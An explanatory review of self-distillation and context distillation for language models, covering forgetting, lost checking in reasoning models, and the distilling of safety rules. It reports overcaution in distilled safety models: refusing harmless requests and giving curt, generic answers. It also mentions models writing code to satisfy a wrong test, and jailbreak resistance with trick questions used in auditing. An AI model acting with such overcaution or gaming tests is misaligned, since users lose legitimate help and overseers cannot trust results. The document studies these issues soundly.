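| Teacher | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| frozen throughout | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| replaced by the student every ten updates | 57.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| takes in 5% of the student at every update | 34.4 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
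| takes in 40% of the student every ten updates | 55.0 | 59.0 | 73.5 | 71.8 |

The last two teachers take in the student's updates at about the same overall rate, so the 20-point difference on AIME comes from how smoothly the teacher changes. The repair mostly restores learning, but on logic puzzles every version, including the one with the best average, still scored about 7 points or more below the original model.

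### Harm to partly related tasks

Those logic puzzles were not part of the training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that tasks partly related to the training are the most vulnerable. They converted each test's questions into numerical representations and measured how far apart the tests were. These are some of their cases with a frozen teacher:

| Trained on | Tested on | Distance | Change in score |
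|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | AIME | 0.01 | +23.7 |
| programming | other programming problems | 0.04 | +13.4 |
| mathematics | GPQA | 0.07 | −4.2 |
| mathematics | logic puzzles | 0.22 | −7.1 |
| science | other tool-use problems | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| science | logic puzzles | 0.33 | +8.2 |
| tool use | logic puzzles | 0.43 | +4.9 |

Their explanation is that tasks very similar to the one being trained benefit, while very different tasks are hardly affected. A task in between may be similar enough to be affected but too different to benefit. In the film review example, training the model to sort reviews into positive and negative might then harm its algebra less than its ability to write a balanced summary of a review.

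The pattern is only suggestive. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, supplies four of the six examples of harm, so the pattern may reflect something about GPQA instead of distance. The hypothesis in *RL's Razor* doesn't predict the pattern either, because it assigns each trained model a single distance, which can't explain why the same training helps one old task and harms another.

Some of the harm is reversible. When the researchers moved the mathematics student's weights halfway back to the original model's, its GPQA score recovered from 58.7 to 62.3 and its logic puzzle score from 74.5 to 76.4, but its AIME score fell from 56.4 to 51.7. This takes no further training, and a developer can choose how much of the new skill to give up.

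### Why a well-informed teacher may move the model too far

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SDPO would cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Suppose that, on a given question, the original model gives a correct solution that checks its working 30% of the time and a correct solution without a check 10% of the time, for a success rate of 40%. The goal is to raise that rate to 80%.

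The way to do this with the least KL divergence is to double the probability of every correct response and divide that of every wrong one by three. The model then still prefers to check its working by three to one. A teacher that has seen a brief solution may reach the same 80% while strongly preferring a brief response:

| | Correct, with a check | Correct, no check | Wrong | Distance from the original |
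|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Closest model with 80% correct | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 nats |
| Teacher that prefers brief solutions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.77 nats |

Distance is the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_0)$, where $Q$ is the distribution in each row. The teacher's extra distance is 0.44 nats. The proof shows that the extra distance always equals the divergence between the teacher and the closest equally successful model, so it can never be negative. A similar result holds for the forward KL. A student that copies its teacher exactly will therefore move at least as far from the original model as it needs to for the same success rate, and further whenever the teacher prefers one correct response over another more strongly than the original model did.

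Reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally if its reward depends only on correctness. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the model closest to the original among those that always succeed. Real neural networks don't fully meet those conditions, and training usually stops well before it converges, so in practice GRPO may also move the model further than necessary.

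The claim that distance from the original model leads to forgetting is less well supported. The proof assumes the hypothesis in *RL's Razor*, so it can't be evidence for that hypothesis. Wang and colleagues also don't report the KL divergence of their trained models from the original. They show that SDPO changed the weights and the content of the responses more than GRPO did, but weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the small-network experiments. Almost any method would also be expected to change the weights more with a learning rate ten times higher.

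### Models that reason at length

A preference for brief solutions does more direct harm to models that solve hard problems by exploring, checking and backtracking. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of that model with a full solution in its prompt, and the prompt introduced the solution in the same words as in SDFT. They tested the students on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each and up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

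All five models scored lower in mathematics, the subject they had trained on. Their average accuracy fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Only the smallest drop, for Olmo-3-7B-Think, is within the margin of error.

Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B point to the solution in the teacher's prompt as the cause:

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| no training | 37.2% |
| copy of itself, with the solution | 30.8% |
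| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |

Training with the larger teacher helped the students, but adding the solutions to the teacher's prompt made it harmful. Both runs covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each attempt, so that limit alone probably didn't cause the damage by teaching the students to stop early. The damage was milder when the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer. When Kaur and colleagues switched off a 4-billion-weight model's reasoning during training and switched it back on for the tests, accuracy stayed at 59%, compared with 53% when they left reasoning on throughout.

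The students' average reasoning length fell from 19,395 tokens to 15,391. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, they did as well as the original models or better, because they reached an answer sooner. They fell behind only when the limit allowed long reasoning. They had learned to imitate a teacher whose reasoning was short because it had been given the solution, but they had to work without it.

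In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" as it reconsidered a step. The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did, so training strongly penalized it. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.9 times per thousand tokens before training and 2.5 times after learning from the larger teacher with solutions. After learning from the larger teacher without solutions, it wrote the word 3.8 times per thousand tokens. Kaur and colleagues don't claim that losing these words caused the drop in accuracy, since they didn't test whether restoring the words would restore accuracy.

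Long reasoning doesn't always lead to failure. SDFT made a version of Olmo-3-7B-Think considerably better at medical questions while shortening its answers by only about 9%. Medical questions may need less trial and error than competition mathematics.

This result also casts doubt on some of SDPO's gains. Kaur and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solves about 80% of AIME problems, but Wang and colleagues measured 33% for the same model. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 14,336 tokens in training. If they used a similar limit in testing, it would explain much of the difference. The rise from 32.7 to 56.4 may then come partly from the model learning to finish within the limit. Training on tool use alone raised the AIME score to 47.7, which is hard to explain as new mathematical skill. Shorter answers could also explain some of the improvement on logic puzzles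 after unrelated training.

### Which failures carry over to worked examples?

The runaway loop requires only that the teacher's weights follow the student's closely, so it could happen with any context. Ye and colleagues also got poor results with a teacher that changed at every update when they distilled a model's notes. SDFT's teacher moves between 1% and 5% of the way toward the student at each update. That range includes the rate at which SDPO collapsed, but SDFT taught three skills in a row without any such failure. In SDPO, a bad habit can reach the teacher through its context as well as its weights, because the solutions in its prompt are the student's own successful attempts. Using a fixed set of human examples and a frozen teacher prevents both.

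Damage that builds up over a sequence of tasks should also occur with worked examples, because it doesn't depend on feedback and a frozen teacher didn't prevent it. How severe it would be is much less certain, because the learning rates differed and SDFT had better results over three skills. Developers who plan to distil many sets of examples should test every earlier skill after each round, because the average in Wang and colleagues' experiment was still rising after the second subject.

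The unnecessary movement described by the excess-KL argument depends on how many correct responses a task allows. A film review has one correct label, so putting labelled reviews in the teacher's prompt can do little to make one correct response more likely than another. When the examples are written solutions, the teacher may adopt their length, layout and choice of method, and the student will copy those along with the skill.

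The loss of checking and backtracking is the damage least likely to occur when the teacher sees a fixed set of examples. In the experiments where it appeared, the teacher had the answer to the very question the student was attempting, so it had no reason to check its work. A teacher shown four solved algebra problems still has to work out the fifth. The risk returns with methods such as SDFT, which give the teacher a worked answer to each question, if the student needs long reasoning to find that answer on its own. Fixed examples could also shorten a model's reasoning if they are all brief. The results from Kaur and colleagues don't settle this, because the solutions they gave the teacher were always for the problem at hand.

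## Can example conversations and safety rules be distilled without weakening the model?

In the first use of context distillation, Askell and colleagues tried to make a model helpful, honest and harmless using fourteen example conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before any of the tests existed. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

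For their main test, the researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Roughly fifty each tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the rest tested other things. Because the answers differed in length, they scored an answer $a$ to a question $q$ by $\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$, which is how much the question raises the answer's probability, and checked whether the better answer scored higher. It did so more often with the conversations in the prompt, with bigger gains in larger models, and distillation worked about as well. Harmlessness improved too, although the conversations contained no examples of it.

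Distillation also beat fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, but the advantage shrank a lot when the researchers put two example conversations in each model's prompt at test time. Distillation had probably taught the model, in part, the format of a dialogue, which a couple of examples can supply.

The models then continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the results for toxicity. Without any intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both reduced toxicity, by similar amounts in the larger models. Some of this reduction may come from how the task was worded, because the prompted and distilled models were asked to finish each opening with something non-toxic, while the untreated models received only the opening.

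Paid raters slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time when they talked to both at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation made the model worse. A prompt with only one conversation lost to the full prompt by a similar margin, winning 44% of comparisons at 13 billion weights and 47% at 52 billion. By this measure, distilling all fourteen conversations worked about as well as keeping one in the prompt. Raters never compared either with a model that had no conversations, since it would rarely have kept to the dialogue format, so we can't work out what share of the prompt's benefit the distilled model kept.

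The same work tested coding only in models with the conversations in their prompts. On HumanEval and a second set of short programming tasks, the conversations made small models write worse programs and the two largest write better ones. A distilled model that perfectly copied the prompted model would have scored the same, but no distilled model was tested on coding. The only general capability test of the distilled models was LAMBADA, where the small drop was about the same at every size.

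### Rules that spill over into harmless requests

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used the method on a model it released to the public. The developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before prompts designed to provoke bad answers, then fine-tuned the model on its replies with that sentence removed from the prompts. For some prompts, they replaced the general sentence with a template for the kind of risk involved, which raised the scores from their safety reward model, a model trained to rate how safe an answer is.

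On ordinary helpful requests, the safety sentence made answers worse and led the model to refuse things it should have answered, so they used the method only on the provocative prompts. Even on those prompts, it could make a good answer vague and full of generic concerns. They therefore kept a distilled answer only if the reward model preferred it to the original. This filter removes answers that became less safe or no safer, but because it scores only safety, it can easily let through answers that became safer but less useful.

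*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that Meta still evaluated the chat model with a safety prompt after distillation, and that this prompt later became the default in the official code.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) extended the idea to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI put the relevant part of its written safety rules in the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, and had a model write reasoning and answers that referred to those rules. A reward model that could see the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then fine-tuned a model on the filtered reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The trained model was meant to remember the rules and apply them in its reasoning, as well as act as if they were present.

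OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models were trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning o1 with the rules removed from its prompt, reinforcement learning, and o1's better reasoning.

### Two recent results that seem to disagree

In 2026 researchers at several companies published on-policy versions. Their papers show that companies are studying the method, but not that their released chatbots depend on it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Alibaba, starts from a written safety policy. A strong language model generates requests that would violate the policy, and a filter keeps those for which the policy changes the answer most. It selects requests where the student assigns a much higher probability to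 the answer it wrote without the policy than to the answer the teacher wrote with it. Training then uses reverse KL on the student's own text, with a frozen teacher.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Unsafe answers, four tests | XSTest | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
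| Distilled | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

XSTest checks whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The general tests are MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH. Distillation slightly raised their average for this model and for the other two that Wu and colleagues trained, which have 3 billion and 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning lowered it by 3.5 to 5.8 points, mostly in mathematics. But the fine-tuned model was imitating answers written by a stronger model, so the comparison again changes both the method and the source of the targets.

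The distilled model was much safer than the same model with the policy in its prompt, and it refused fewer harmless questions. The lower refusal rate is a little surprising, since the prompted model was the teacher. It probably arose because the training requests were all harmful, so the distilled model was never trained on the teacher's overcautious responses to harmless questions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, got much less encouraging results with models that take both images and text. The teacher's prompt contained a "constitution", a list of safety principles with instructions for handling high and low risks. On one set of requests, a judge preferred the distilled Qwen3-VL-4B to the original 65% of the time for safety but only 25% of the time for helpfulness. Two equal models would each get 50%. The distilled model's answers were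 also shorter and more formulaic. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the techniques and warned that people widely consider them abusive, while the distilled model declined to help and suggested reading about sanctuaries.

The problem came from the teacher, which gave short, cautious answers because of the constitution. Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL made this worse by heavily penalising anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding a forward-KL term where the teacher was uncertain kept most of the helpfulness, at 46%, but removed almost all of the safety gain.

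These two papers measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Exam questions and mathematics problems have fixed answers, so a model can score just as well on them after its replies to open questions have become curt and unhelpful. XSTest would detect a refusal but not an answer that lacked substance. Wu and colleagues may have avoided the problem, or their tests may have failed to detect it.

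To remedy this, Wen and colleagues first retrain the teacher with the constitution in its prompt. On ordinary requests, the teacher learns to give the answers the original model gave without the constitution. On risky requests, it learns from stronger models' answers, which the original model reworded and the researchers sampled to match that model's usual answer length. With this teacher, the student won 78% of the comparisons on safety and 81% on helpfulness.

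That model's general capability fell only slightly. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell from 74.8 to 72.7, compared with 57.3 after reinforcement learning. When the teacher's training left out the original model's own answers, the student scored only 64.6, which supports the idea that targets close to the original model's usual outputs do less damage. Even with those answers included, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on two tests of plain questions about pictures fell by 3 to 4 points.

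### How much of the signal is about safety?

A safety prompt also changes a model's wording in ways unrelated to safety, and a loss over every token teaches the student those changes too. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured this for models that reason at length, using a teacher with instructions to refuse. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between teacher and student. The researchers sorted these tokens by how the teacher's predictions differed from the student's. Some differences concerned safety, such as the teacher favoring "Wait" where the student was about to continue with "The". But just over half of the divergence on these tokens, or about two-fifths of the entire training signal, came from punctuation, filler words, differences in confidence and other changes unimportant to safety.

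Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore apply the loss only where the prompt changes the teacher's predictions in ways that concern safety, and only near the start of each response, because the teacher often fails to correct an answer that has already gone wrong. The student trains on about 2% of its tokens. They report that it is safer and better at reasoning than a student trained on all of them, in models of up to 32 billion weights. This goes against the argument that matching the teacher at more positions preserves more of the model's capability, since a long safety prompt changes the teacher's predictions at many positions.

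### A test on an unrelated subject

Ye and colleagues tested whether distilling a prompt harmed the model on subjects the prompt didn't cover. Their "safety" prompt told the model how to classify posts as hateful or not, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals. The teacher was a frozen 7-billion-weight model with the prompt, and the student had 3 billion weights. On 500 medical questions, the student trained on-policy stayed at its original level, about 4 points above the student trained off-policy. It was also better at classifying posts.

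Four points is 20 of the 500 questions, and a single score on that many questions has a standard error of up to 2.2 points from chance. The result is some evidence, but it comes from one pair of students, which differed in the direction of the divergence as well as in the text. The gain in classification wasn't universal either. Llama-3.2-3B classified 31% of posts correctly without the prompt, 70% with it, and 83% after distillation with either kind of training.

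### Instructions to forget

An instruction to keep quiet about something is an extreme kind of safety rule, and here the losses are larger. Besides the invented authors of TOFU, Pang and colleagues tried their refusal training on RWKU, which asks about real celebrities, and MUSE-News, which uses news articles. As before, they also trained on material that the model was supposed to keep. The table shows how far the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

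| Test | Model | To forget: before | To forget: after | To keep: before | To keep: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Llama3-8B | 76.9 | 16.0 | 87.6 | 77.1 |
| News | Llama2-7B | 63.9 | 25.6 | 55.2 | 32.5 |
| Invented authors | Llama2-7B | 98.5 | 0.3 | 98.2 | 93.8 |
| Invented authors | Qwen3-8B | 93.3 | 0.3 | 91.4 | 67.6 |

The loss on the news articles was not inevitable, since a model that had never seen the articles to be forgotten scored 55.0 on the ones to keep, almost exactly the same as the original model. In the last row, Qwen3-8B's answers about the remaining invented authors overlapped about a quarter less with the correct answers, although its combined score for retained knowledge rose slightly.

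Other unlearning methods often do no better. On the celebrity questions, the alternatives scored between 73.7 and 81.4 on retained knowledge, and all forgot less than the distilled model. On the news articles, the distilled model retained slightly more than any other method that forgot enough to qualify. So the loss of knowledge seems to come from unlearning in general at least as much as from distillation. Like TOFU, the two added tests cover only factual knowledge.

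### When the prompt contradicts the training text

In context distillation, the training target changes with the teacher's prompt. Another method keeps the target text fixed and changes only the prompt before it. In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers of a certain length. They added a prefix to each request asking for shorter or longer answers than those in the data, then tested the model with a range of prefixes.

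The model's average behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the prefix. When the training answers were a quarter of the length the prefix would normally produce, the model's answers after training were about half as long as before, averaged over the test prefixes. Their explanation is that a model learns from the gap between what it predicts from the prompt and what the text contains. By the same reasoning, a student model would learn very little from context distillation if the safety rules stayed in its prompt.

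The contradictory prefixes also taught the model to pay less attention to instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how much its answer length still varied when different prefixes asked for different lengths, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are the results when the training answers were fairly short:

| Prefix during training | Variation in length afterwards |
|---|---|
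| no training | 0.81 |
| none | 0.89 |
| asks for fairly short answers | 0.82 |
| asks for long answers | 0.58 |
| asks for very long answers | 0.29 |

With no prefix, or one that agreed with the data, the model still followed length requests as well as before. With a prefix that strongly disagreed with the data, it lost most of this ability. The prefix's effect may depend on the behaviour being trained. Training the model on honest solutions to programming problems, so that it would stop writing code to satisfy a deliberately wrong test case, led to about the same result with every prefix.

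Ordinary context distillation avoids this conflict because the student isn't trained to withhold anything requested in its prompt. Safety rules are a partial exception, because refusals go against the user's request. A student trained on thousands of refusals could conceivably become worse at following harmless instructions too. Wu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Liu, Sun and colleagues all tested general capability, but none included a test such as IFEval that would detect this.

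### What disappears along with the prompt

Anyone with access to a prompt can read it, edit it to see what changes, or delete it. Askell and colleagues list this readability among the advantages of prompting. After distillation, a developer who wants to know which rules the model follows has to infer them from its answers, and the result depends on the questions asked. In the celebrity experiment, the model's answers to plain questions about the people it should forget had an overlap of only 5.9 with the correct answers, but the overlap was 29.2 when the questions were attempts to trick it. A developer who tried only plain questions would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

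Distilled rules are also harder to edit. A developer who kept the original weights or trained a separate adapter can remove everything that was distilled, but removing a single rule means distilling again without it. Wu and colleagues present their method as a quick way to keep up with changing policies. It may well be quicker than collecting new examples of safe answers, but it will always be slower than editing a sentence in a prompt.

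However, a rule in the prompt is often easier to get round than a distilled one. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 43% of attempts to trick it when the policy was in its prompt, and to 15% after distillation. Developers can also recover some of what they lose through distillation. OpenAI's models sometimes mention the relevant rule in their reasoning, which gives a reader something to check, although the rule as learned in training may differ from the written one. A developer who keeps the old model and its prompt can also compare both models' answers to the same requests, but this will reveal only changes that affect those requests.
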